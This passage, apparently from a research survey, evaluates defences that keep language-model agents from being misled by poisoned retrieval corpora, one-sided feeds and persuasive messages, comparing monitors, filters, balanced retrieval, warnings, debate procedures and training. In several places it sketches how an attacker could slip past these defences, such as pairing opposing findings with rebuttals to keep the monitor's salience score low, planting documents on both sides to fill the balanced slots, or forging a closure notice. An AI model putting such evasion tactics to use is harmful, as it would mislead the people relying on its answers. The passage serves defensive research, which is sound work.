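This detector flags sound arguments at least as often as misleading ones. A higher threshold would not help with Qwen3-8B, because its dispersion was usually higher for supported narratives than for attacks. There were only 48 supported narratives, but the gap between flagging 10% of them and flagging 81% to 100% is far too large for the sample size to explain.

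The airport example shows why this happens. Suppose someone adds a post that quotes an official closure notice, and this post alone raises the model's probability from 10% to 99%. Its pull of 6.8 nats increases the dispersion of the feed from 1.1 to 3.0, so adding good evidence makes the feed look more suspicious by this measure.

Deletion has the same weakness. Removing one favourable lozenge trial lowers a trusting reader's log-odds by 1.4 nats whether the author described every trial or hid five others. The size of the drop depends on how the reader weighs that trial, so it can't reveal what is missing.

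A similar problem affects TRACE, a separate influence-based detector that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. TRACE finds the words in each retrieved document that most affect the model's answer and raises an alarm if the same words recur across documents. At one setting, it detected 88.1% of poisoned sets and wrongly flagged 13.2% of honest ones. The false alarm rate rose to 39.2% for honest sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, though there were only 17 such sets, each read by three models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE cannot distinguish honest agreement between documents from malicious agreement.

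### How Grounded Monitor works

Grounded Monitor, which Hu and colleagues introduced with these experiments, checks whether the evidence supports a claim rather than whether it influences the agent. It takes a feed and the claim as input and runs three steps before the agent gives its verdict.

GPT-4.1-mini gives each post one of four labels. A post "grounds" the claim if the claim must be true whenever the post is accurate, and is "abductive" if it makes the claim more plausible without establishing it. A post can also "undermine" the claim or be "irrelevant" to it.

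Posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers are abductive evidence for the claim that the airport has closed. A closure would explain them, but so could a storm that left the airport open. A post that accurately quotes an official closure notice grounds the claim.

The monitor treats each abductive post as an assumption, withdraws all these assumptions and checks whether anything still supports the claim. The posts themselves stay in the feed the agent reads.

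This step uses software that He, Hu and colleagues built for long conversations (*Grounded Continuation*, 2026). The software records which earlier statements each conclusion rests on. If someone withdraws a statement, the software uses this record to flag the conclusions that depended on it. In one test scenario, a team chooses a document-editing system partly based on an assumption about how long people will work on each document. When that assumption fails, the software has to flag this choice but not a separate decision about access control.

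Grounded Monitor needs very little of this method so far. Because it has one claim and no links between assumptions, the step only has to check whether any post has the label "grounds".

**Deciding whether to raise an alarm.** The monitor also calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim, which Hu and colleagues call its salience:

salience = (grounding posts + abductive posts − undermining posts) / half the number of posts, rounded up.

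It sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The alarm goes off if salience is at least 0.5 and no post grounds the claim.

Suppose the airport feed has seven posts. Five describe delays and crowds, one reports that a flight has just landed, and one is about parking prices. Half of seven, rounded up, is four, so salience is (5 − 1) / 4 = 1 and the alarm goes off. If the closure notice replaces the post about parking, salience is still 1, but the alarm does not go off because one post now grounds the claim.

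This formula could miss adversarial messages that state the opposing case. If four of seven posts favour the claim and three report opposing evidence, salience is (4 − 3) / 4 = 0.25, which is too low to trigger the alarm. An attacker might escape detection by including the opposing findings along with rebuttals. This would depend on how the classifier labels a post that reports a finding and then dismisses it, which Hu and colleagues did not test.

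The monitor also doesn't check whether a post is accurate. A post that falsely quotes a closure notice would get the label "grounds" and turn the alarm off. Omitting an accuracy check is reasonable in a study of truthful posts, but a deployed monitor would also need a fact-checker.

### An easy comparison and a harder one

Hu and colleagues tested detection on 158 rumours. They matched each misleading feed with an equally long feed of randomly chosen reports from the same event, in chronological order. The monitor raised an alarm on 144 of the misleading feeds (91.1%) and 7 of the chronological ones (4.4%).

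The chronological feeds are easy to tell apart from the misleading ones because they barely promote the claim. Their average salience was 0.09, compared with 0.90 for the misleading feeds, so a low rate of false alarms on them does not show that the monitor can recognise a sound argument.

The researchers also composed 80 feeds that promoted true claims, using the same procedure as for the misleading feeds. These were a much harder test. Their average salience was 0.889, so salience alone could not distinguish them from the rumour feeds (AUROC 0.502). Posts that grounded the claim helped somewhat, since 38.8% of the true-claim feeds contained one, compared with 6.3% of the rumour feeds.

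That leaves 49 of the 80 true-claim feeds without a grounding post. Any of these with a salience of at least 0.5 would set off the alarm. Hu and colleagues do not report how many did, but the average salience of 0.889 is possible only if at most 17 of the 80 feeds fall below 0.5. The alarm must therefore have gone off for between 32 (40%) and 49 (61%) of the true-claim feeds. Of the 148 rumour feeds without a grounding post, 144 reached the threshold. If true-claim feeds without a grounding post did so equally often, the false alarm rate on true claims was about 60%.

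Some of these alarms are correct about the evidence, because a claim can be true even though the posts in a feed do not establish it. Such an alarm would still lead the user away from a true conclusion. Other alarms may come from classification errors, or from claims that no single post establishes but several together do. Telling these cases apart would require someone to check the labels, which came from the same model that had written the feeds. Hu and colleagues suggest that the classifier could return the relevant text with each label so that a separate verifier could check it.

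### What the accuracy gains mean

To test whether the monitor helps agents decide, the researchers used four open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. Whenever the monitor raised an alarm, the agent received a warning that the posts were truthful but did not establish the claim, along with an instruction to answer "uncertain" instead of "true" if the claim had only this kind of support. Monitored agents could answer "uncertain" for any feed, but baseline agents could answer only "true" or "false".

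Decision accuracy rose for every model, by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with real names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers regenerated the feeds with invented names.

An answer counts as correct if the agent accepts a true claim or does not accept a rumour. "Uncertain" counts as not accepting, so it is correct for every rumour and wrong for every true claim. Because the test has 158 rumours and 80 true claims, an agent that never accepted anything would score 158/238, or 66.4%.

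The monitored agents scored 68.3% to 76.8% with invented names. The weakest beat an agent that rejects everything by only 1.9 points, and the strongest beat it by 10.4. Every model scored lower with real names, so the weakest scored below 68.3%.

General caution could also explain part of the improvement. If a model accepts *d* percentage points fewer claims of both kinds, its accuracy changes by

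(158*d* − 80*d*) / 238 = 0.33*d*.

A 34-point fall in acceptance would be enough to produce a gain of 11.2 points, even if the model got no better at telling true claims from rumours. The largest gain, 29.0 points, would require an 88-point fall. The same four models had accepted only 67% to 79% of rumours in the main experiment, so their acceptance could not have fallen uniformly by that much. At least in this case, the monitored agent was probably more selective as well as more cautious.

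Hu and colleagues report only a combined score for rumours and true claims. Separate results for true claims would show how much useful information the agents lost. A score of 76.8% could come from an agent that rejects every rumour and accepts 31% of true claims, or from one that accepts every true claim and rejects 65% of rumours. For the score of 68.3%, the agent could have accepted as few as 6% of true claims.

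The alarm carries some information. If the estimate of 60% false alarms is right, an agent that rejected every claim with an alarm and accepted the rest would score about 74% on the feeds with real names, 7 or 8 points more than an agent that rejected everything.

The experiment also added the warning and the "uncertain" answer together. To separate their effects, researchers would need to offer "uncertain" without any warning. They could also attach the same warning to every feed to test whether it matters which feeds receive it. In each case, they should report the numbers of both accepted rumours and accepted true claims.

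### Conclusions that need several facts

Grounded Monitor evaluates each post separately. It uses earlier posts to identify whom a pronoun refers to, but not as additional evidence. If two posts establish a claim only when combined, it labels both "abductive", and the alarm can go off even though the reasoning is sound.

Hu and colleagues give the example of a plane that descended rapidly. One post reports its altitude, and another reports a lower altitude a minute later. Neither post establishes a rapid descent alone, but together they do if they refer to the same aircraft. Only 8 of the 80 true claims in the test required this kind of interpretation, and the feeds for two of those 8 contained a grounding post. The sample is therefore too small to show much about how the monitor performs on such claims. In the artificial worlds, models correctly accepted 97% to 100% of the claims that needed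 several steps, but this labelling rule would leave all of those claims without a grounding post.

Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured the same difficulty in retrieval-augmented generation. Many systems check retrieved passages one at a time and drop any that do not seem to support an answer. Kumar tested this with questions that need two or more passages, such as which government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One passage names Shirley Temple as the actress, and another gives her post.

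A small model scored how well each passage supported an answer. On questions that a single passage could answer, its scores distinguished necessary from irrelevant passages with an AUROC of 0.927. On three sets of questions that needed several passages, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.64. Dropping low-scoring passages produced worse answers than keeping every passage.

When Kumar gave the model both necessary passages together, the AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.881. Length did not explain the improvement, since pairs with one necessary and one irrelevant passage were longer but received much lower scores. In these tests, the statement being checked included the correct answer, which a real system would not have.

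However, a monitor can't simply try every combination of posts, because even seven posts form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. A monitor that reads all the posts together also risks making the same unsupported connection as the agent. The judge that reviewed five analysts' reports could see the whole feed, and it still accepted more than half of the rumours.

Breaking the claim into parts reduces this risk, because each part then needs its own evidence. To accept that Merabet was the first victim, a monitor would need evidence that the attackers killed him and that they had killed nobody earlier. The published summary of the feed contains only the first. For the plane, the monitor would look for two altitudes, the time between them and confirmation that both altitudes are from the same aircraft.

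Hu and colleagues propose a monitor of this kind but have not built one. Kumar's results suggest that finding the right parts will be difficult. Sub-questions supplied by the dataset raised the AUROC for passages needed in a later step from 0.546 to 0.840. Sub-questions that a language model wrote after reading one retrieved passage raised it to only 0.637, and those written without that passage did no better than the original question.

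Even a perfect list of parts would not be enough to judge the claim about the lozenge. Trials never strictly prove that it works, so a monitor that demands proof would flag an honest review of eight favourable trials as well as a selective account of three. The monitor would have to estimate how strongly the trials support the claim, which would require finding out how many trials there were.

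## Warnings, balanced retrieval, reasoning and training as defences

A useful defence has to help a model keep a right answer when a message is misleading, but still let it give up a wrong answer when a message validly corrects it. A model that never changed its answers would resist every misleading message, but it would also keep all its own mistakes.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) introduced DuET-PD, which tests whether a model resists misleading persuasion and accepts correction. After the model answers a question, a persuader argues over several turns for a wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o answered only 27.3% of the knowledge questions correctly.

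Suppose that a model starts out right on a share *p* of questions, gives up a right answer with probability *m*, and accepts a valid correction with probability *c*. Then

final accuracy = *p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *c*.

With *p* = 0.7, *m* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.6, the model ends up right on 74% of questions. It would be right on only 70% if it never changed its answers, and on 72% if a defence halved both *m* and *c*. At these rates, never changing an answer improves accuracy only if the model starts out right on more than 75% of questions. An agent reading about a breaking event or an obscure product may well start below that.

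Most studies of defences measure only resistance. Their gains could come from better judgement or from plain stubbornness.

### Warning the reader about the author's purpose

Wan and colleagues proposed Deceptive Intent Shielding, a defence against the invented evidence that MisBelief produces. An analyst model reads each piece of evidence and describes what its author seems to be trying to do, for example citing selectively or framing a fact misleadingly. The system puts this description before the evidence as a warning to the reader model. The defence does not check facts, because the invented evidence is hard to disprove.

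The table shows average belief in subtle distortions, on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Reader model | Claim alone | Evidence, no warning | Warning by GPT-4.1 | Warning by GPT-5 | Warning by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

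The evidence raised readers' belief in the distortion, and GPT-4.1's warnings removed 56% to 67% of that rise. However, GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, and a defender will rarely have the attacker's own model as an analyst. GPT-5's warnings removed 27% to 35%, and Qwen2.5-72B's removed 20% to 30%. With either of these two analysts, every reader still leaned towards believing the distortion.

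The main tests used only false claims, so they do not show how a warned model would treat honest evidence. Wan and colleagues did check whether a model can recognise a text's purpose, and GPT-5 classified about 99% of the invented pieces as directly or indirectly supporting the claim. But the only other category was opposition, and an honest report in favour of a true claim would also count as support. The result shows that GPT-5 can tell whether a text supports or opposes a claim, which is much easier than telling whether its author is being deceptive.

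Researchers could measure that drawback by attaching the analyst's warnings to genuine evidence for true claims. As with Grounded Monitor, they could also attach one general warning to every text to check whether the analysis of intent adds anything.

In the lozenge example, an analyst might notice that the manufacturer's text describes only favourable trials. This would help if the agent then looked for other trials. If the agent only lowered its belief, it would also penalise an honest author who described three favourable trials because no others existed.

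### Asking the model to examine the argument

A defence that takes fewer resources is to instruct the model to check a message's logic before accepting it. *Reasoning or Rambling?* gives a good reason to try this, because in its experiments length could persuade a model almost as well as reasoning.

In these experiments, a persuader argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that the listener had answered correctly. The persuader changed the listener's answer 46.3% of the time with its message alone and 65.8% of the time when it also shared its private reasoning. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length, the rate was still 62.3%. Repeating the conclusion produced the highest rate, 70.9%. Content did have some effect, since substituting another model's reasoning about the same question lowered the rate to 32.4%, perhaps because that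 reasoning conflicted with the message.

The researchers then instructed listener models to identify anything misleading, wrong or irrelevant in the message, explain why it should be ignored, and answer from the facts and their own knowledge. Several listener models were persuaded less often, although the paper plots these gains without exact values. The persuader throughout was Llama-3-8B, a small model.

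On factual questions, the study counts only cases where the listener started with the right answer, so a listener that ignored every message would get a perfect score. The instruction also favours rejecting the message, since the listener is told to look for faults in it but not for points that might justify a change of mind. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction can suppress useful updating and that a persuader could adapt to it.

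Checking the argument also does little against omission, because there is no faulty statement to find. Telling the model to rely on its own knowledge would help only if it already knew about the missing evidence.

### Balancing the retrieved documents

Yang and colleagues tried to change what the model reads. Their defence against one-sided but factual documents sits between the search component and the model:

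1. The search component returns 50 documents in order of relevance.
2. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 as supporting the position, opposing it or neutral.
3. The system selects the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If a group has too few, it looks further down the list.
4. An added instruction tells the model that the material may be unbalanced, and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side equally instead of favouring longer or more forceful documents.

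The researchers tested the selection and the instruction separately to see which mattered. The table gives the stance score of Claude Opus 4.8, where 0 means its answers favoured neither side overall.

| Documents added by the attacker | No defence | Instruction only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five supporting per topic | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Seven supporting per topic | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
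| Five opposing per topic | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| Seven opposing per topic | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the improvement came from balanced retrieval. The instruction alone barely helped against opposing documents, probably because a model cannot weigh arguments it has not received.

The defence has no step for identifying the attacker's documents, and many of them are still selected. With seven supporting documents per topic, an average of 1.2 of the five selected documents came from the attacker, compared with 1.7 without the defence. A rival method, which selects documents that differ in content, selected slightly fewer of the attacker's documents (1.0). It also selected fewer when the attacker's documents were opposing ones (0.9 compared with 1.0), but the resulting score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for balancing without the instruction. The effect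 of an attack therefore depends on which other documents are selected as well as on how many of the attacker's are.

Yang and colleagues also measured how the defence affects answer quality and response time when there is no attack. Another model rated answers with and without the defence on a five-point scale. With the defence, coverage of the arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51 and relevance from 4.72 to 4.88, while source support and accuracy hardly changed. Two human raters compared 50 pairs of answers and, on average, also preferred the defended ones. The classifier added only about 1.5% to the response time on a graphics processor.

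An attacker who knew the rule could write documents for both sides. If two strong supporting documents and two weak opposing ones all ranked highly, they would fill four of the five places. The defence would then give the model a mixed-evidence message that looks balanced. Yang and colleagues did not test this attack.

The classifier is another weak point. It labelled 90.5% of the attacker's documents correctly, and when it erred, it usually mistook one side for the other. With seven documents added per topic, at least one of the five selected documents was mislabelled for 23% to 30% of questions. A document that states one side's case to rebut it would probably be especially hard to label.

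### When balance misleads

The questions in this test had no accepted answers, so an even-handed response was a reasonable goal. Requiring even-handedness could do harm when the evidence mostly points one way.

Suppose each of the eight lozenge trials has its own document. Together they put the probability that the lozenge works at about 6%. The balancing rule would select two favourable trials and two unfavourable ones, which cancel out, so an undecided reader would stay at 50%. If there were 20 trials, 17 of them unfavourable, the rule would still select two of each, even though the full record would put the odds against the lozenge at more than 200 million to one.

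The number of sources on each side is part of the evidence for a factual claim, and retrieving a fixed quota from each side discards that information. The number matters less for a question such as whether voting should be compulsory, which depends partly on values. A system that balances its sources therefore needs to distinguish factual questions from those that depend partly on values.

The system could also give the model the number of documents it found on each side. An attacker could inflate that count with repeats, so the system would have to count independent trials instead of pages. The added instruction is to present disagreement only if a question is genuinely contested, but the model would have to judge this from a selection of documents that always makes the question look contested.

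### Filtering out documents that do not fit

Other defences try to remove false material before the model reads it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) tested three such filters, including their own, GLAD. They had a language model write five fluent but false sentences for each training claim in two fact-checking benchmarks. These sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence in one benchmark and 7.4% in the other.

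GLAD takes the 20 sentences retrieved for a claim and keeps the 10 that fit best with the rest. It scores each sentence on how close its meaning is to the others' and how unusual its vocabulary is. TrustRAG sorts the sentences into two groups by meaning and drops the smaller group. RAGDefender groups sentences by vocabulary and also searches for isolated ones.

The table gives the fact-checker's F1 scores out of 1, averaged over five runs. RAWFC has three possible verdicts and LIAR-RAW has six.

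| Benchmark and search model | Clean evidence | Contaminated, no filter | RAGDefender | TrustRAG | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, smaller | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.545 | 0.570 |
| RAWFC, larger | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| LIAR-RAW, smaller | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.201 | 0.236 |
| LIAR-RAW, larger | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.226 | 0.239 |

GLAD recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also removed 70% to 86% of the false sentences, but it discards half of what the search returns, so discarding sentences at random would remove 50%.

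The researchers contaminated only the fact-checker's training evidence and kept the evidence for the test claims clean. The results therefore concern a fact-checker trained on contaminated evidence, not an agent that reads a misleading page while answering a question. The attacker also did not adapt to the filter.

On clean evidence, GLAD changed the score by at most 0.012, which is less than the variation between runs. This check is useful, but it does not show how GLAD treats a valid correction that contradicts everything else the search found. If the manufacturer's pages dominate the results for the lozenge, GLAD would tend to discard the one report of an unfavourable trial because it does not fit the rest, whereas stance balancing would reserve a place for it.

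### Separate advocates and challengers

Another approach is to have one model argue from the evidence and another look for objections. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 claims in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* Each claim came with a fixed set of passages that mixed evidence from professional fact-checks with passages about other claims. Nobody had tampered with the passages, so the test measures how well the procedure interprets evidence, not how well it resists an attacker.

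A hearing has five steps:

1. An Advocate proposes findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation.
2. A Challenger proposes counter-evidence and missing qualifications without seeing the Advocate's reply.
3. A program checks that each quotation appears in the passage cited.
4. An Auditor judges what each quotation establishes, without learning who proposed it or what it was supposed to show.
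5. The program keeps the findings on which the Auditor and the proposer agree, and derives a verdict from them or abstains.

The table compares ways of using the same 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5 9B.

| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority of five readings, passages reordered each time | 196 | 18,678 |
| Hearing alone | 164 | 17,244 |
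| One reading, replaced by the hearing's verdict if it reached one | 195 | about 21,000 |

The hearing alone did worse than a single reading because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single reading judged correctly. When the hearing did reach a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the single reading. Used as a second opinion, it corrected 16 wrong verdicts and overturned 7 right ones, a net gain of nine, but asking the same model five times gained about as much at a similar cost.

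For 45 of the claims, the correct verdict was that the evidence conflicted. No version of the hearing got any of these right, whereas the single reading got seven right. The program returns this verdict only if the Auditor accepts findings on both sides, which happened in 2 of the 958 verdicts that hearings reached across the study. An abstention on such a claim is safer than a wrong verdict, but the user does not learn from it that the sources disagree.

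Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the fact-checkers' evidence and left only the unrelated passages. Single readings and hearings still produced verdicts on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of these verdicts may have come from the models' memory, but assigning a model to look for missing qualifications did not make the procedure reliably detect that the relevant evidence was gone.

A larger Auditor, or one from a different developer, did not help either. The share of correct verdicts stayed between 77% and 81%. The roles all read the same passages, so none of them could supply evidence that those passages left out.

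### Does reasoning help?

Several studies found that models are easier to mislead when they reason before answering. When Hu and colleagues asked two small open-weight models to think step by step about Generative Montage feeds, acceptance of the target claims rose by 3.1 points in one and 4.7 in the other. The second figure is uncertain because the paper gives two different baselines for that model. In Wan and colleagues' MisBelief tests, Qwen-turbo's belief in false claims was 23.1% higher with reasoning than without.

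The ADMIT results are mixed on whether reasoning protects a model. The attack succeeded more often on the reasoning model o1-mini than on GPT-4o when one of ten passages was misleading, but less often when five were. The two models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* reports the opposite effect. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Switching it on reduced how often they gave up a correct answer by an average of 3.4 points when they saw only the persuader's message, and by 10.4 points when they also saw the persuader's reasoning. Asking ordinary models to think step by step helped only slightly.

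Reasoning had a less consistent effect on opinions. Hunyuan-7B moved much less towards one persuader's position when it reasoned (0.53) than when it didn't (0.87), where a higher number means more movement. With the other three persuaders, reasoning changed the score by at most 0.04.

These findings may conflict because the tasks differ. A model that has answered a multiple-choice question correctly can work out the answer again and notice that the persuader is wrong, but a model reading MisBelief's evidence has no calculation to repeat, and its reasoning may mainly connect the pieces into a coherent account. This explanation would fit Igoe and colleagues' finding that reasoning brought Qwen3-30B much closer to consistent updating on structured data.

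That explanation is incomplete, because reasoning also raised Qwen-turbo's final belief in overt falsehoods, many of which the model should have been able to reject from its own knowledge. A better test would run both tasks on the same models, with reasoning on and off.

Reasoning could also make a model respond more strongly to both sound and misleading text. Deceptive Intent Shielding gives weak evidence for this. Among the four readers, Qwen-turbo with reasoning had one of the highest belief scores before GPT-4.1's warnings and the lowest after them. But Wan and colleagues did not report the warnings' effect on the version without reasoning. If reasoning does make models more responsive in general, it would raise both *m* and *c*, and tests that use only false claims would show only the harm.

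### Training models to resist and to accept

Developers can also train a model to handle persuasion better. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) argued early on that such training must include examples of both resisting and accepting persuasion. Its method, Persuasion-Balanced Training, generates dialogues between models and trains a model to prefer resisting in some and changing its answer in others. Models trained on only one of these behaviours did poorly on the other. Balanced training gave the best overall results, and it made the results of debates between two models depend less on which model spoke first.

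DuET-PD reached a similar conclusion a year later by training Llama-3.1-8B on a balanced set of misleading and corrective dialogues. The model's accuracy under misleading persuasion on safety questions rose from 4.2% to 76.5%, and it became more receptive to corrections. Training it only to resist persuasion did not produce both improvements.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, trained models only to resist persuasion. Six models answered yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech, then read up to four rounds of messages arguing for the wrong answer. The researchers collected cases in which a model had given up a right answer. They used 400 to train each model to identify the rhetorical tactics and keep its answer, and held back 100 for testing.

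For comparison, they also tried simply instructing models to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. Robustness in the table is 100% minus the percentage of questions on which a model changed a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | No defence | Instruction | Training | Training, model also asked for its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
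| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 30.5% |

Training worked very well for GPT-4o-mini but hardly at all for the Llama models. Different training methods may explain some of this gap, because the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the other models with a technique that adjusts only a small number of added parameters. The instruction came within 8 points of training for every model that training helped much, and it worked far better than training for Llama 3.3-70B.

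Huang and colleagues do not report whether the trained models would still accept a valid correction. They did check that the models could still answer most questions before any persuasion began, but a model that never changed its answers could also pass that check. GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% could reflect good judgement or a near-total failure to change answers. The measure also counts a question that a model gets wrong from the start as a success, since the model has no right answer to lose.

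Asking models to state their confidence was a poor defence. In people, stating an attitude repeatedly can strengthen it, so the researchers expected the request to make models more robust. Before any training, it instead lowered average robustness in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini's robustness fell by 18.7 points on average, though Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2-3B often became more robust. The request also undid most of the benefit of training for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-72B (see the right-hand column of the table).

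When a model eventually changed its answer, its stated confidence started at about 4.2 out of 5 and fell over the rounds before the change. A separate monitor might use such a decline as an early warning. It would need to estimate confidence without asking the model during the conversation, and to distinguish a model that is being misled from one that is correctly losing confidence in a wrong answer.
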